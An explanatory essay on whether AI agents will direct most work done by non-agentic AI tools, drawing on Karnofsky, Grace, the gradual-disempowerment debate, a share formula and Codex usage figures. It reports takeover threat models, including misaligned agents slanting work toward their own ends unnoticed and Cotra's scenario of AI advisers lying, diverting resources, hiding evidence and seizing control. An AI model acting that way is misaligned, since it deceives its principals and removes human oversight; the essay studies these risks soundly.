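# Whether AI agents will come to direct most of the work done by non-agentic AI

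## The question, and what is meant by cognitive labour, tools and agents

Much of the useful cognitive work done by artificial intelligence (AI) comes from programs with no aims of their own, such as those that predict a protein's shape or rank routes across a city. Until recently, a person nearly always decided what to ask such a program and what to do with the answer, either case by case or by writing every step of a script. Developers now also build AI agents, systems that work towards an objective over many steps, and these can make such decisions too. Whether agents will come to direct most of the work done by non-agentic programs is an open question, and the answer affects how much power agents could gather.

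Protein research already has examples of both arrangements. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. Biologists use it routinely. For example, *The Use of Heterologous Antigens for Biopanning* (Aripov, Zaykovskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for nanobodies (small single-domain antibodies) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and lists AlphaFold among its keywords alongside laboratory methods such as phage libraries.

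Agents use it too. In the Virtual Lab, which a different group published in *Nature* in 2025, a "principal investigator" agent set the agenda, specialist agents proposed methods and a critic agent looked for errors. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe the agents' pipeline in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. A protein language model scored possible mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each candidate would fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta, a physics-based design program, refined the fit. The pipeline yielded 92 candidate nanobodies. People contributed about 1% of the content, oversaw the work and ran the laboratory experiments. The 1% figure understates their part, since people also chose the problem.

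AlphaFold returns a structure for a sequence, whoever sends the sequence. The two projects differed in who directed the tool, meaning who decided what to run it on and what to do with its output. People and agents can also share those decisions. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a brief with mandatory requirements, and the agents decided when to call a fold predictor and other antibody tools.

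Three claims are easy to confuse: that AI will do most of the thinking, that AI agents will direct most of that thinking, and that they will direct it against people's wishes. Each can be true without the next. AI tools could do most of a society's thinking with people querying them directly. Agents could also direct nearly every tool while doing just what their principals (the people or organisations they act for) want.

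### Two instruction sets

Cognitive labour is useful thinking, such as perceiving, predicting, designing, planning or deciding, whoever or whatever does it. A tool AI returns an output on request and pursues no objective beyond that request. An AI agent has an objective, either its own or one somebody gave it, and chooses and carries out steps towards it over time.

Others draw the boundaries differently. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data-protection authority CNIL, notes that no definition of an AI agent is universally accepted, and that a February 2026 report from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists about ten. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, "using tools as needed to achieve specific goals". By that description, directing tools is part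 of what makes something an agent.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did much to popularise the contrast between tools and agents. Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, partly because he thought it had neglected this distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program has no goal that would be served by the user taking the route, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone.

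Karnofsky then wrote the difference out as two sets of instructions, which share a first step. Given a fixed body of data $D$, the program calculates which action would do most for some parameter $P$:

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; P(a \mid D)$$

An agent's second step is to execute $A^{*}$, while a tool's is to display it in a form that a user can follow, along with its probable intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose either step wherever they can separate the calculating from the acting, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have shown a list of candidate answers with their scores.

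Karnofsky concluded that a very capable AI in tool mode would be extremely useful and much safer than the same AI in agent mode. He was picturing a person reading the tool's output. But nothing in the tool's instructions specifies a human reader, and a program that shows a route to a driver can return the same route to another program. A tool can therefore keep every property Karnofsky valued, including having no motive to deceive, while an agent using it supplies the objective.

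In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run effects of AI, describes the same difference as a division of labour. She observes that a non-agentic system might do almost the same thinking as an agent, but someone would still need to look at the objective, work out what would achieve it, and ask for that. Agency, she writes, means "automating this high-level strategizing".

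Suppose a shopkeeper wants more profit. Tools can forecast demand, suggest prices and draft advertisements, but the shopkeeper has to realise that a forecast would help, ask for it before setting the prices, notice when it looks wrong and decide when to stop. With an agent, the shopkeeper asks for more profit and the agent makes these decisions. They may be a small part of the thinking involved, but they determine what the rest of it is for.

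A little evidence suggests that this layer affects the results. Kim and colleagues report that in the Virtual Lab, teams of agents with defined specialist roles and a dedicated critic arrived at coherent strategies, while teams of generic agents repeated the same debates and often failed to settle on a strategy.

### Why the line is one of degree

Karnofsky's two instruction sets make the difference between tools and agents look binary, whereas Grace treats goal-directedness as closer to a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A thermostat with a better algorithm is a little further along, followed by one that also controls the windows. A system far along the spectrum takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire.

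The far end of the spectrum is the utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and a utility maximiser always takes the action that it expects to score highest. Grace explains that this worries people because a maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, whatever it wants. Someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes could in principle agree on red cubes, but they become rivals if each project might fail for lack of energy.

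No physical system is a true maximiser, because the calculation is intractable. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything, including a human being, that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser. Her "weak pseudo-agents" make some desired result much more likely while behaving even less like maximisers than people do. One could be built from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent unless someone had included reflexes that lead it to alter itself. Grace adds that a single scale may be the wrong picture, since a tendency to modify oneself seems to be a different quality from consistency in judging options.

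A system can direct tools without being close to a maximiser. The antibody-designing agents are probably weak pseudo-agents in Grace's sense. They work to a brief in a narrow field, call a few programs and stop. If systems like these multiplied until they issued most of the requests that tools receive, agents would direct most non-agentic work, even if none of them had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

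Tools can also be hard to distinguish from agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people ask for driving directions in order to follow them, so a popular route planner changes the traffic whether or not it controls any cars. It adds that an agent which takes no action except to answer questions has reduced itself to a tool. Karnofsky allowed for intermediate cases. He imagined a tool that proposes what further data to collect, and programmers who stop reviewing some of those proposals once the tool has proved reliable. The system comes closer to acting by itself as they review fewer proposals.

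*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model as a learned predictive core joined to an engineered runtime, the surrounding software that converts the model's text into tool calls and code. The same core can answer a question and stop, or it can sit inside a runtime that keeps it working towards a goal. A second protein-design system shows how much the runtime contributes. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) put a language model in charge of the program Rosetta, and the system matched specialised models and human experts on standard design tasks. Prompting alone often failed to produce valid Rosetta commands, and the system depended on a structured environment that the researchers had built around the program. The agent here is the whole assembly, and its builders can make it more or less autonomous without changing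 the model.

### More thinking, and new parties to use it

In April 2026, Grace returned to the subject with a simpler frame in *AI*, a short essay on the AI Impacts blog. Grace (2026) argues that AI brings two separate changes that people tend to treat as one.

One change is a far larger supply of cognitive labour. Useful thinking used to come almost entirely from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to scale up, but machines can produce it in bulk. This also changes who has it. Each person has one brain's worth of thinking, and although people sell much of it to employers, they keep some to follow politics, negotiate and look after their own interests. The chief executive of a large company might indirectly control a million times as much thinking as one person, but Grace reckons that what people keep for themselves is still a large part of the world's total. Cheap machine thinking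 could instead be concentrated among a few owners, and ordinary people, who already struggle against professional political spin, would then face much more of it.

The other change is the arrival of many new agents. Grace calls them "guys" to avoid jargon, meaning anyone or anything that has its own goals and acts on them in the world. Thinking can also come in what she calls a "non-guy format". Tools think, in effect, but they probably lack an agenda, a rich enough understanding of the world to act in it, and the ability to act independently. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A large language model answering a question, for example, arguably has the understanding but no agenda. Until now, the only way to make a new strategically relevant guy was to have a child. With AI, people can create as many as they like, and nobody understands well what these systems value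 or what they would do if humans could not stop them.

Grace thinks that probably none of this would be an extinction risk by itself. A flood of new cognitive labour "seems actively great" on its own, and a more unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. She is alarmed by the combination: the new cognitive labour can be distributed very unequally, it seems likely to go mostly to the new agents, and those agents may have values that leave little room for human flourishing.

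The middle step, about who will control the thinking, has the least support in the essay. Grace argues that an agent is worth much more to a buyer than a bundle of tools that a person has to use. This is a good reason to expect a great many agents, but a weaker reason to expect that the agents, rather than their buyers, will decide what the thinking is for.

### Where the question enters the case for AI risk

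The best-known argument that AI could end human control of the future is about agents. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, whose primary author is Grace, sets it out, assuming that humanity will at some point build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the danger. The argument has three premises.

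1. At least some of these systems are likely to be goal-directed, in the modest sense that they systematically choose actions which make some states of the world more probable than others. Goal-directed systems are worth money, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent goals may have reasons to make itself more consistent.
2. The outcomes they prefer will probably be about as bad as human extinction. Goals that are both useful and safe seem hard to find, whereas useful and dangerous ones are easy ("increase this company's revenue"), and nobody has a dependable procedure for giving a powerful system any particular goal.
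3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will either destroy humanity quickly or accumulate power and resources until they control what happens.

The conclusion is that superhuman AI would by default bring about a future as bad as extinction. AI Impacts rates the argument "suggestive but not watertight".

This outline hardly mentions tools, but its third premise, that agents would beat humanity, depends on what tools humans have. One counterargument that AI Impacts lists is that agents should be compared with humans who have the latest technology, including other AI systems. In her 2022 essay, Grace gave the example of an art-making agent, which would have been far faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tool versions of whatever agents can do,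 the agents' lead may stay small.

Grace also doubted that individual brilliance confers much power. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician. She suspected that if any one person did save the project a lot of time, it was more likely someone who ran it than someone who did the science. An AI agent's power likewise depends on the thinking it can direct as well as on its own ability.

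The total amount of thinking on each side therefore matters, and Grace complained that the standard argument left it out. She wrote that AI systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, while systems that amount to a million present-day civilisations probably can. She also asked how much of the new thinking would be goal-directed, how much of that would serve the systems' own goals, and how much of that would go towards taking power. In her reassuring scenario, much of AI's thinking is not goal-directed and so does not count towards an attempt to take power.

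The work done by tools can be ignored only if agents do not direct it. In an invented example, people do 10 of every 100 units of cognitive labour, agents do 10 in their own reasoning, and tools do the other 80. If people direct all the tools, they command 90 units and the agents command 10. If agents direct the tools, they command 90 and people command 10, even though no machine has become more capable and the share of thinking that is itself goal-directed is still small. This change is dangerous only so far as the agents are misaligned, meaning that they pursue ends their principals did not intend and would reject. It would also matter whether the misaligned agents worked together, since 90 units split among thousands of agents with unrelated aims differ from 90 units devoted to one plan.

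Access to more tools also does not always help an agent get more done. In the experiments of Alpman and colleagues, agents with tools followed instructions much better, meeting every mandatory requirement in 98% or more of runs, against 73% to 87% without tools. But tools slightly lowered the share of designs that improved on the starting antibody, as scored by a computer model of how tightly an antibody binds. When agents had only past designs and their scores to work from, that share was 42% to 59% without tools and 22% to 38% with them. The researchers' full system of several agents performed about as well as an established statistical optimiser that uses no agent. This was one narrow task, scored by a computer and never tested in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about power over a society. It does suggest that adding up the output of the tools within an agent's reach, as in the example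 with invented numbers, can overstate what the agent gains.

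## What it means to control a tool's work

A supermarket chain licenses a program from a software firm to forecast demand. A buyer in the fruit department asks the program how many strawberries the shops will sell next week. Her manager reads the answer and decides how many to order, and head office can cancel the order or stop using the program. Each of them controls the program in some sense. The software firm owns it, the chain has permission to use it, the buyer chooses the requests, the manager decides what to do with the answers, and head office can stop or overrule the buyer and the manager.

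Direction covers only the requests and the answers, so the buyer and her manager together direct the program. If the chain gave both their jobs to an AI agent, the agent would direct the program. The software firm would still own the program, the licence would still be in force, and head office could still cancel an order.

A party has effective control of a tool's work if its choices in fact settle what the work goes towards. A rough test is whether the work would have gone to something different if that party had wanted something different. The manager passes. Head office passes if somebody there reads the orders and cancels the bad ones, but if nobody looks, its wishes make no difference until the strawberries rot. The power to overrule therefore counts only to the extent that someone notices problems and acts on them. Ownership and permission count even less directly, when they give someone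 that power or when the others take the threat of losing the program seriously.

Several parties can pass the test at once. In her 2022 essay, Grace complained that "control" is a vague concept in arguments about AI risk, and that people seem to assume it is zero-sum when it is not. The supermarket is an example of her point, since the manager can get better at reading forecasts without head office losing any control.

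### Four cases

Suppose a coding agent is adding a feature to a company's software. It queries a search engine, writes code, and runs a compiler, which translates the code into a form a machine can run and lists any errors. The agent repeats these steps until the errors are gone. An engineer then reads every changed line and accepts or rejects the change.

The agent directs both tools. It chose each query and decided how to respond to each error message, and the engineer may never learn about most of these queries and errors. But she picked the feature, and nothing reaches the product unless she is satisfied with it, so she effectively controls the result. A count based on who sends requests to tools would classify this project as directed by an agent, even though a person is in charge of it.

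Her control is incomplete because she sees only the finished change. She cannot object to a query that disclosed some of the company's code, or choose an approach that the agent tried and dropped.

Now suppose she gets busy and starts approving changes without reading them. She still has the right to reject a change, but if the agent had written something she would have hated, it would have gone in anyway. She keeps control of the broad aim, because if she had asked for a different feature, she would probably have got it. Even that depends on the agent. One that does what she meant will follow her wishes in the details too, while a misaligned one can add things she would never have accepted. Reading the changes gave her a check that worked whatever the agent was aiming at, and without it she can rely only on the agent's good behaviour.

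The ability to check can also fade. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system too much) erodes military users' ability to operate a system responsibly and to have justified confidence in it. If the same holds for code, an engineer who has not read any for a year may no longer be able to judge it.

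A navigation app raises a different problem, because the tool seems to be steering the people. Suppose most drivers in a city follow the same app. Each driver still directs it by entering a destination and deciding whether to take the suggested route, so each has effective control of her own trip. But no driver controls which streets fill up. The company that wrote the app's scoring rule could, for example by penalising routes past schools so that cars go elsewhere. If nobody at the company has thought about schools, nobody has chosen how much traffic passes them, and that traffic results from the scoring rule and the drivers' habit of following the app. The app has a large effect on the city without directing anything, so its effect should not count towards the agents' share.

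The company could put an agent in control here with one change, by letting it adjust the scoring rule to keep people in the app for longer. Drivers would still choose every request, but the agent would have considerable influence over where the traffic went. Counting requests would miss that influence entirely, though it overstates agents' control in the case of the careful engineer.

In the last case, no single part is an agent. *Decomposing Agency* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides agency into having goals, understanding the situation, planning and being able to act, and argues that separate systems can supply these. One of its examples is a listed company. As a legal entity, the company has the goal of creating value for its shareholders and can appoint a chief executive, but it cannot think and relies on its board to do so.

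A company could replace its board with a planning program. Every Monday a script sends the program the company's accounts and goal, the program returns a plan, and the company's other software carries it out. The program alone is a tool, and the company would do nothing without it. But together they pursue an objective week after week, which makes the combination an AI agent. If one week's plan involves running a pricing model and changing prices to match, the combination is directing the pricing model, even though none of its parts is an agent by itself.

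A comment on *Decomposing Agency* warns that people could accidentally build a harmful optimiser in much this way, by connecting a system that only answers questions to one that only acts. The essay maps out possible designs, which doesn't establish how often people will build them. One of its writers remarked a year later that it raises many more questions than it answers.

### The ownership objection

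Agents might direct a great deal of work without gaining any power. Grace's 2022 essay makes a similar argument, starting with where people's power comes from. A person of average intelligence in a rich country today can have drinks from overseas, furniture and instant messages, while a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The difference comes from what society has accumulated, and individuals get a share of it mostly by selling their labour and spending the money.

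An AI system would presumably have to do the same, but Grace thinks it quite plausible that such systems will get no wages, because nobody needs to pay them to do the work. She also thinks it plausible that people will own and run them. The owners would then sell the work to customers and keep the proceeds. An agent that directs a thousand tools for a retailer, for example, would make money for the retailer and keep none of it. It may also have no right to hold property, vote or sign a contract in its own name.

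Grace allows one exception. A system that writes advertisements could satisfy the brief and also slant the text a little towards its own ends, gaining some influence without being paid. This exception matters more as agents direct more of the work. In the invented economy where agents command 90 units of cognitive labour and people 10, agents that slanted 1% of their share would divert only 0.9 units. At a little over 11%, they would divert as much as people command in total. Whether slanting could reach that level depends on whether owners would notice it, and an owner who does not read the work, like the engineer who does not read the code, may not.

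She also compares AI systems with corporations. Large corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and are not aligned with human values, so most of the standard argument for AI risk ought to apply to them, yet people do not generally regard them as a threat to human survival. Grace suggests that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous, or that the humans in them may be able to rein them in to some extent. If humans are the restraint, the comparison is less reassuring about a corporation in which agents have replaced the people.

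### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) generalizes that explanation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need them, and that ownership and voting rights may not be enough to keep these systems serving people once they no longer do. The argument has six premises.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that societal systems such as the economy and the state broadly give people what they want today, though nothing guarantees that they always will. It attributes this to two kinds of human influence. People steer the systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought. The second influence is easy to overlook, the paper argues, because nobody has seen it absent. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview, "Life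 can only get so bad when you're needed." In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order.

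The best evidence for this premise comes from rentier states, which live on oil or other external income. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that needed their citizens less, became more independent of them as a result, and could keep elites and the army loyal by distributing the money. The evidence is decent, but other things matter too. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

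According to the third premise, both kinds of influence weaken as the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought. Strikes don't work against an employer who can replace the strikers at once, and software does not refuse orders on grounds of conscience unless somebody designs it to. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the calculator took over arithmetic but still needed a person who understood when to use it, whereas AI systems can increasingly make that decision too. As long as people direct the tools, institutions will still need many people, even if the tools do nearly all the other thinking. If agents take over the directing, most of that need will disappear.

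The other premises explain how a loss of influence could become severe. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, and attempts to contain it can shift it elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be less poor, but they would rely on the state for their living when it no longer needed their taxes. If all these systems drift in the same direction, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even the ability to secure necessities such as food. In a milder version, they stay rich in absolute terms and lose only their relative influence.

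None of this requires an AI system to want power. Each system can do what its user asked while the overall result drifts away from what anyone wants, as with the drivers and the school streets. The argument therefore does not depend on agents being misaligned with their principals, although misalignment would worsen every problem it describes.

Kulveit and colleagues also answer the ownership objection, but this is the weaker part of their case. They cite Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), which disputes the idea that humanity could live as a rentier class on the output of an AI economy. Millidge's historical example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats owned land, however, while the entrepreneurs owned factories. The example shows that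 owning the old kind of capital may not be enough, but the owners in Grace's argument would own the AI systems themselves.

Legal rights can outlast the power they used to carry. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who officially make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. An older example is the British monarchy. Monarchs still give formal assent to every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708.

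Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, describes a whole society in the position of the engineer who approves work unread. In her 2023 description of an "obsolescence regime", quoted by AI Impacts, AI advisers and employees make a huge volume of important business, government and military decisions. People have little understanding of the reasons for these decisions and little role beyond "rubber-stamping them". Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Cotra is mainly concerned about misaligned AI. She argues that if the advisers had goals of their own, they could easily lie, divert resources and hide the evidence, and eventually seize control openly.

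In such a society people might also become reluctant to use whatever veto they had kept. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people will come to see it as irresponsible to involve humans in important decisions once machines are the better alternative. He compared this with the way employers avoid hiring twelve-year-olds.

### Replies, and the premises they attack

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions the account of why states serve their citizens. He doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so crucial, and adds that regular people do not have much effective sway as it is. He still accepts the argument's conclusion. Even if developers solve the problem of aligning AI with its users, he expects people to voluntarily grant AIs more and more power until the AIs control the future.

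Others doubt that institutions will stop relying on human thought any time soon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake. It draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and notes that most of them rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. This is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt sophisticated models. It gives less reassurance that people will keep control, since these institutions let simple formulas shape serious decisions about people's lives. Slow adoption also doesn't refute the third premise, because the premise could still come true later.

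The fullest reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author describes as very rough. It mainly disputes the inference that people who lose their wages will also lose their influence. It grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, then all income is capital income and goes to people. If they do earn something, their pay may fall to their running costs because it is easy to make more of them, and governments could tax any income above those costs at more than 50%. The notes also argue that competition doesn't force anyone to let AI systems own things, since an owner can compete perfectly well by letting her AIs make as much money for her as they can, without any oversight.

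That owner has kept her property but given up directing how it is used. Whether she still has effective control depends on whether her agents do what she would want. The notes reflect this by repeatedly setting aside the case of misaligned AI. They also include a concession that the economic argument might work if imperfectly aligned systems made more and more of the decisions about production and consumption without representing the people they acted for.

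Owners might still protect themselves by switching systems. An owner who stays aware of what her AI systems are doing can replace one that serves her badly, even if she doesn't understand how either the old system or the new one works. This goes against the premise that people will lose their deliberate influence along with their jobs. Ordinary shareholders are an encouraging precedent, since most have little idea what their companies do from day to day but still make money from them.

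It is hard for an owner to stay aware of what her systems are doing. If everything she knows about them comes from those systems or others like them, she will notice a problem only if they report it honestly. Switching also does little when every firm in an industry uses agents that do the same damaging thing because it is profitable. An owner who switches alone loses business, and the damage continues. To stop it, she would need a law that also binds her competitors, and so a government that still responds to people like her.

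*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more persuasive against the final premise, that humanity as a whole would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the leading countries. If alignment works, they will have truthful advisers who can warn them before they lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal. The author finds it hard to see how this group would be disempowered, and guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. On this view, agents could direct nearly all tools while a very small group of people kept effective control.

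Later in the same notes, the author tries to construct the strongest version of the argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, people do not want to be aware. Around 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more sell products based on it, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are a fine use of resources. More careful owners use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share shrinks. Being able to switch systems does not help, because people switch to the ones that tell them what they like to hear.

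Some replies accept that people would make fewer decisions but deny that this is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, that an aligned AI could handle many decisions better, and that handing decisions to it could increase people's effective control. That is possible if control means that outcomes follow people's wishes. A patient who leaves the details to a good surgeon is more likely to get the result she wants than one who insists on directing the operation. The two sides also make similar proposals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, developing AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people's interests, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents them politically. Either proposal would increase the share of work that agents direct.

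Matthew Barnett, in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and asks whether gradual, peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial ethical standpoint. Like Millidge, he uses the example of the aristocrats, who lost influence because of the industrial revolution. People do not generally regard that loss as bad. Barnett questions only the judgement that the outcome would be a catastrophe, and none of the argument's causal premises. But the aristocrats lost influence to other humans, whose happiness most people already cared about. To apply the example to AI, one would have to think that what the AI systems did with the future would be similarly valuable.

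## How the share is counted, and what present figures show

How much influence people stand to lose depends partly on how much work agents direct, so it helps to be able to count it. Let $H$ be the cognitive labour that people do, $A$ the labour that agents do themselves and $T$ the labour that tools do, all in the same unit. Let $c$ be the fraction of $T$ that agents direct. The agent-directed share is then

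$$s = \frac{A + cT}{H + A + T}$$

In a hypothetical economy, people do 40 units of thinking, agents do 10 and tools do 50. If agents direct a fifth of the tools' work ($c = 0.2$), they direct 10 units on top of their own 10, so their share is 20%. If $c$ rises to 0.8, they direct 40 units on top of their own 10, and their share rises to 50%, although no system has changed. If a tenth of the agent-directed work served misaligned ends, that would be 2% of the economy's thinking in the first case and 5% in the second.

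Agents direct most of the work done by tools when $c$ exceeds one half. They direct most of *all* thinking when $s$ exceeds one half, which is a different condition. Solving for $c$ gives

$$c > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - A}{2T}$$

In the invented economy the right-hand side is 0.8, so agents could direct three quarters of the tools' work and still direct less than half of the total. The two thresholds are the same only when people and agents do the same amount of thinking themselves. If agents did 60 units, people 10 and tools 30, agents would direct 60% of the total even if people directed every tool. We can therefore infer little about $c$ from evidence that agents do a lot of work, and most present evidence is of that kind.

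### What the formula leaves out

An agent that runs a purchasing department might tell a clerk which suppliers to phone and what to ask them, but the formula counts the clerk's thinking as undirected human labour. Adding $dH$ to the numerator, where $d$ is the fraction of human labour that agents direct, could fix this. If agents directed a tenth of the human labour in the invented economy, their share would rise from 50% to 54% when $c$ is 0.8.

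Shared direction is harder to fix, because the formula treats every piece of tool work as having one director. If an agent asked for the supermarket's strawberry forecast and the manager still set the order, counting the forecast would require a rule for dividing it between them. Scripts raise a similar problem. A person who writes a script to run a forecasting program every night directs that program, even though the script makes each request. But agents now write a lot of scripts. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the AI company Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. If Claude writes the nightly script because an engineer asked for a weekly sales report, it is unclear whether the engineer or Claude directs the forecasting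 program. Where scripts make most of the requests, the answer could decide whether $c$ is above one half.

The formula also ignores effective control, so an engineer's coding agent adds the same amount to $A$ whether or not she reads its changes.

### Choosing a unit

Output tokens, the fragments of text that language models write, are the easiest unit to count, because AI companies charge by the token. But people don't produce tokens when they think, and most specialised tools don't output them either. AlphaFold, for example, outputs a set of coordinates. A wordy model also scores higher than a terse one that gives the same answer.

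Computing power can be used to measure the work of every kind of program, but applying it to brains requires a speculative conversion rate. Oddly, by this measure, a program seems to do less thinking whenever someone makes it more efficient.

The work of people, agents and tools can all be measured in hours of equivalent human work, meaning how long people would have taken to do the same thing. But these hours are estimates, and some tools do things that no number of people could do by hand.

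Economic value is probably the closest of the four to what matters, but it is also the hardest to measure. When an agent and a tool each contribute something that would be useless without the other, there is no single correct way to divide the value between them. Price can also be a poor guide to how much power a piece of thinking confers, since a plan for winning an election might cost very little.

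The choice of measure can reverse the answer. In an invented example, a chemist at a drug company runs one large simulation of how a molecule binds to its target, which saves 500 hours of laboratory work. In the same week, an agent has a language model summarise 10,000 scientific papers, each of which would have taken a person 15 minutes. The simulation and the summariser are the only tools the company uses.

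| Unit | Chemist's simulation | Agent's summaries | Agents' fraction, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 0 | 5 million | 100% |
| Computing power (processor-hours) | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Equivalent human work (hours) | 500 | 2,500 | 83% |
| Value to the company | $400,000 | $100,000 | 20% |

So the agent directs either nearly all of the company's tool work or hardly any of it.

### Tokens at OpenAI

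*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide their work between ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, and Codex, its agent for programming and office work, which can read files, run commands and use other software. The researchers all work for OpenAI as employees or contractors, so they could use records that outsiders cannot see. They added up the output tokens that each group of users generated with the two products and calculated Codex's share. On 11 June 2026 it was 99.8% among OpenAI's own staff, 63.3% among users with business accounts and 16.5% among users with personal accounts.

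The share is much lower when users are counted instead of tokens. Only 17.3% of the business users had used Codex at all in the previous 28 days, and fewer than 1% of the personal users had. For the average engineer with a business account, Codex produced 26.8% of output tokens, but it produced 88.3% of the tokens from those engineers as a group. The figures differ because many engineers never use Codex, while those who do use it a lot. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The individual average better describes how a typical engineer works, but the group share is more relevant to how much work agents do, since a few heavy users can account for most of it.

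Token counts can also grow much faster than useful work. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The researchers probably weren't getting 50 times as much done. Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the growth in tokens to the switch from chatting to agents.

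They also estimated equivalent human hours for a 0.1% sample of personal Codex accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. A language model read the requests and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This shows that people are asking for bigger tasks, but it doesn't measure the total hours of work or whether Codex completed the tasks.

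In the formula, the tokens that Codex writes belong to $A$. A plain ChatGPT answer belongs to the human-directed part of $T$, because a person is directing the tool. Johnston and colleagues therefore compared agents' own work with only one part of tool work. Their percentages leave out human thinking and every tool outside the two products. For example, a simulation that an OpenAI researcher starts by hand isn't counted on either side of the comparison.

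The percentages are still indirectly connected to $c$. When someone stops asking ChatGPT questions and gives the job to Codex, human-directed work leaves $T$. Agents then direct a larger share of the remaining tool work, even if they send no more requests to tools.

OpenAI's staff are also far from typical. They can use as much AI as they like, they know the models well, and the company trained them to use Codex across their work. The figures also change quickly. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in the spring of 2026, so the June figure for businesses could already be badly out of date.

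### Tools built for agents to call

Another approach is to look at the tools agents could use. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, did this in *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026). In May 2026 its researchers collected descriptions of 696,291 tools from seven public directories. The tools all follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. A typical tool lets a model query a database or add an event to a calendar.

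The researchers matched each tool to the most similar task in O*NET, a database that breaks American occupations down into tasks, and used a language model to judge whether the tool could carry out the whole task. Only 2.6% of the tools could. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no matching tools.

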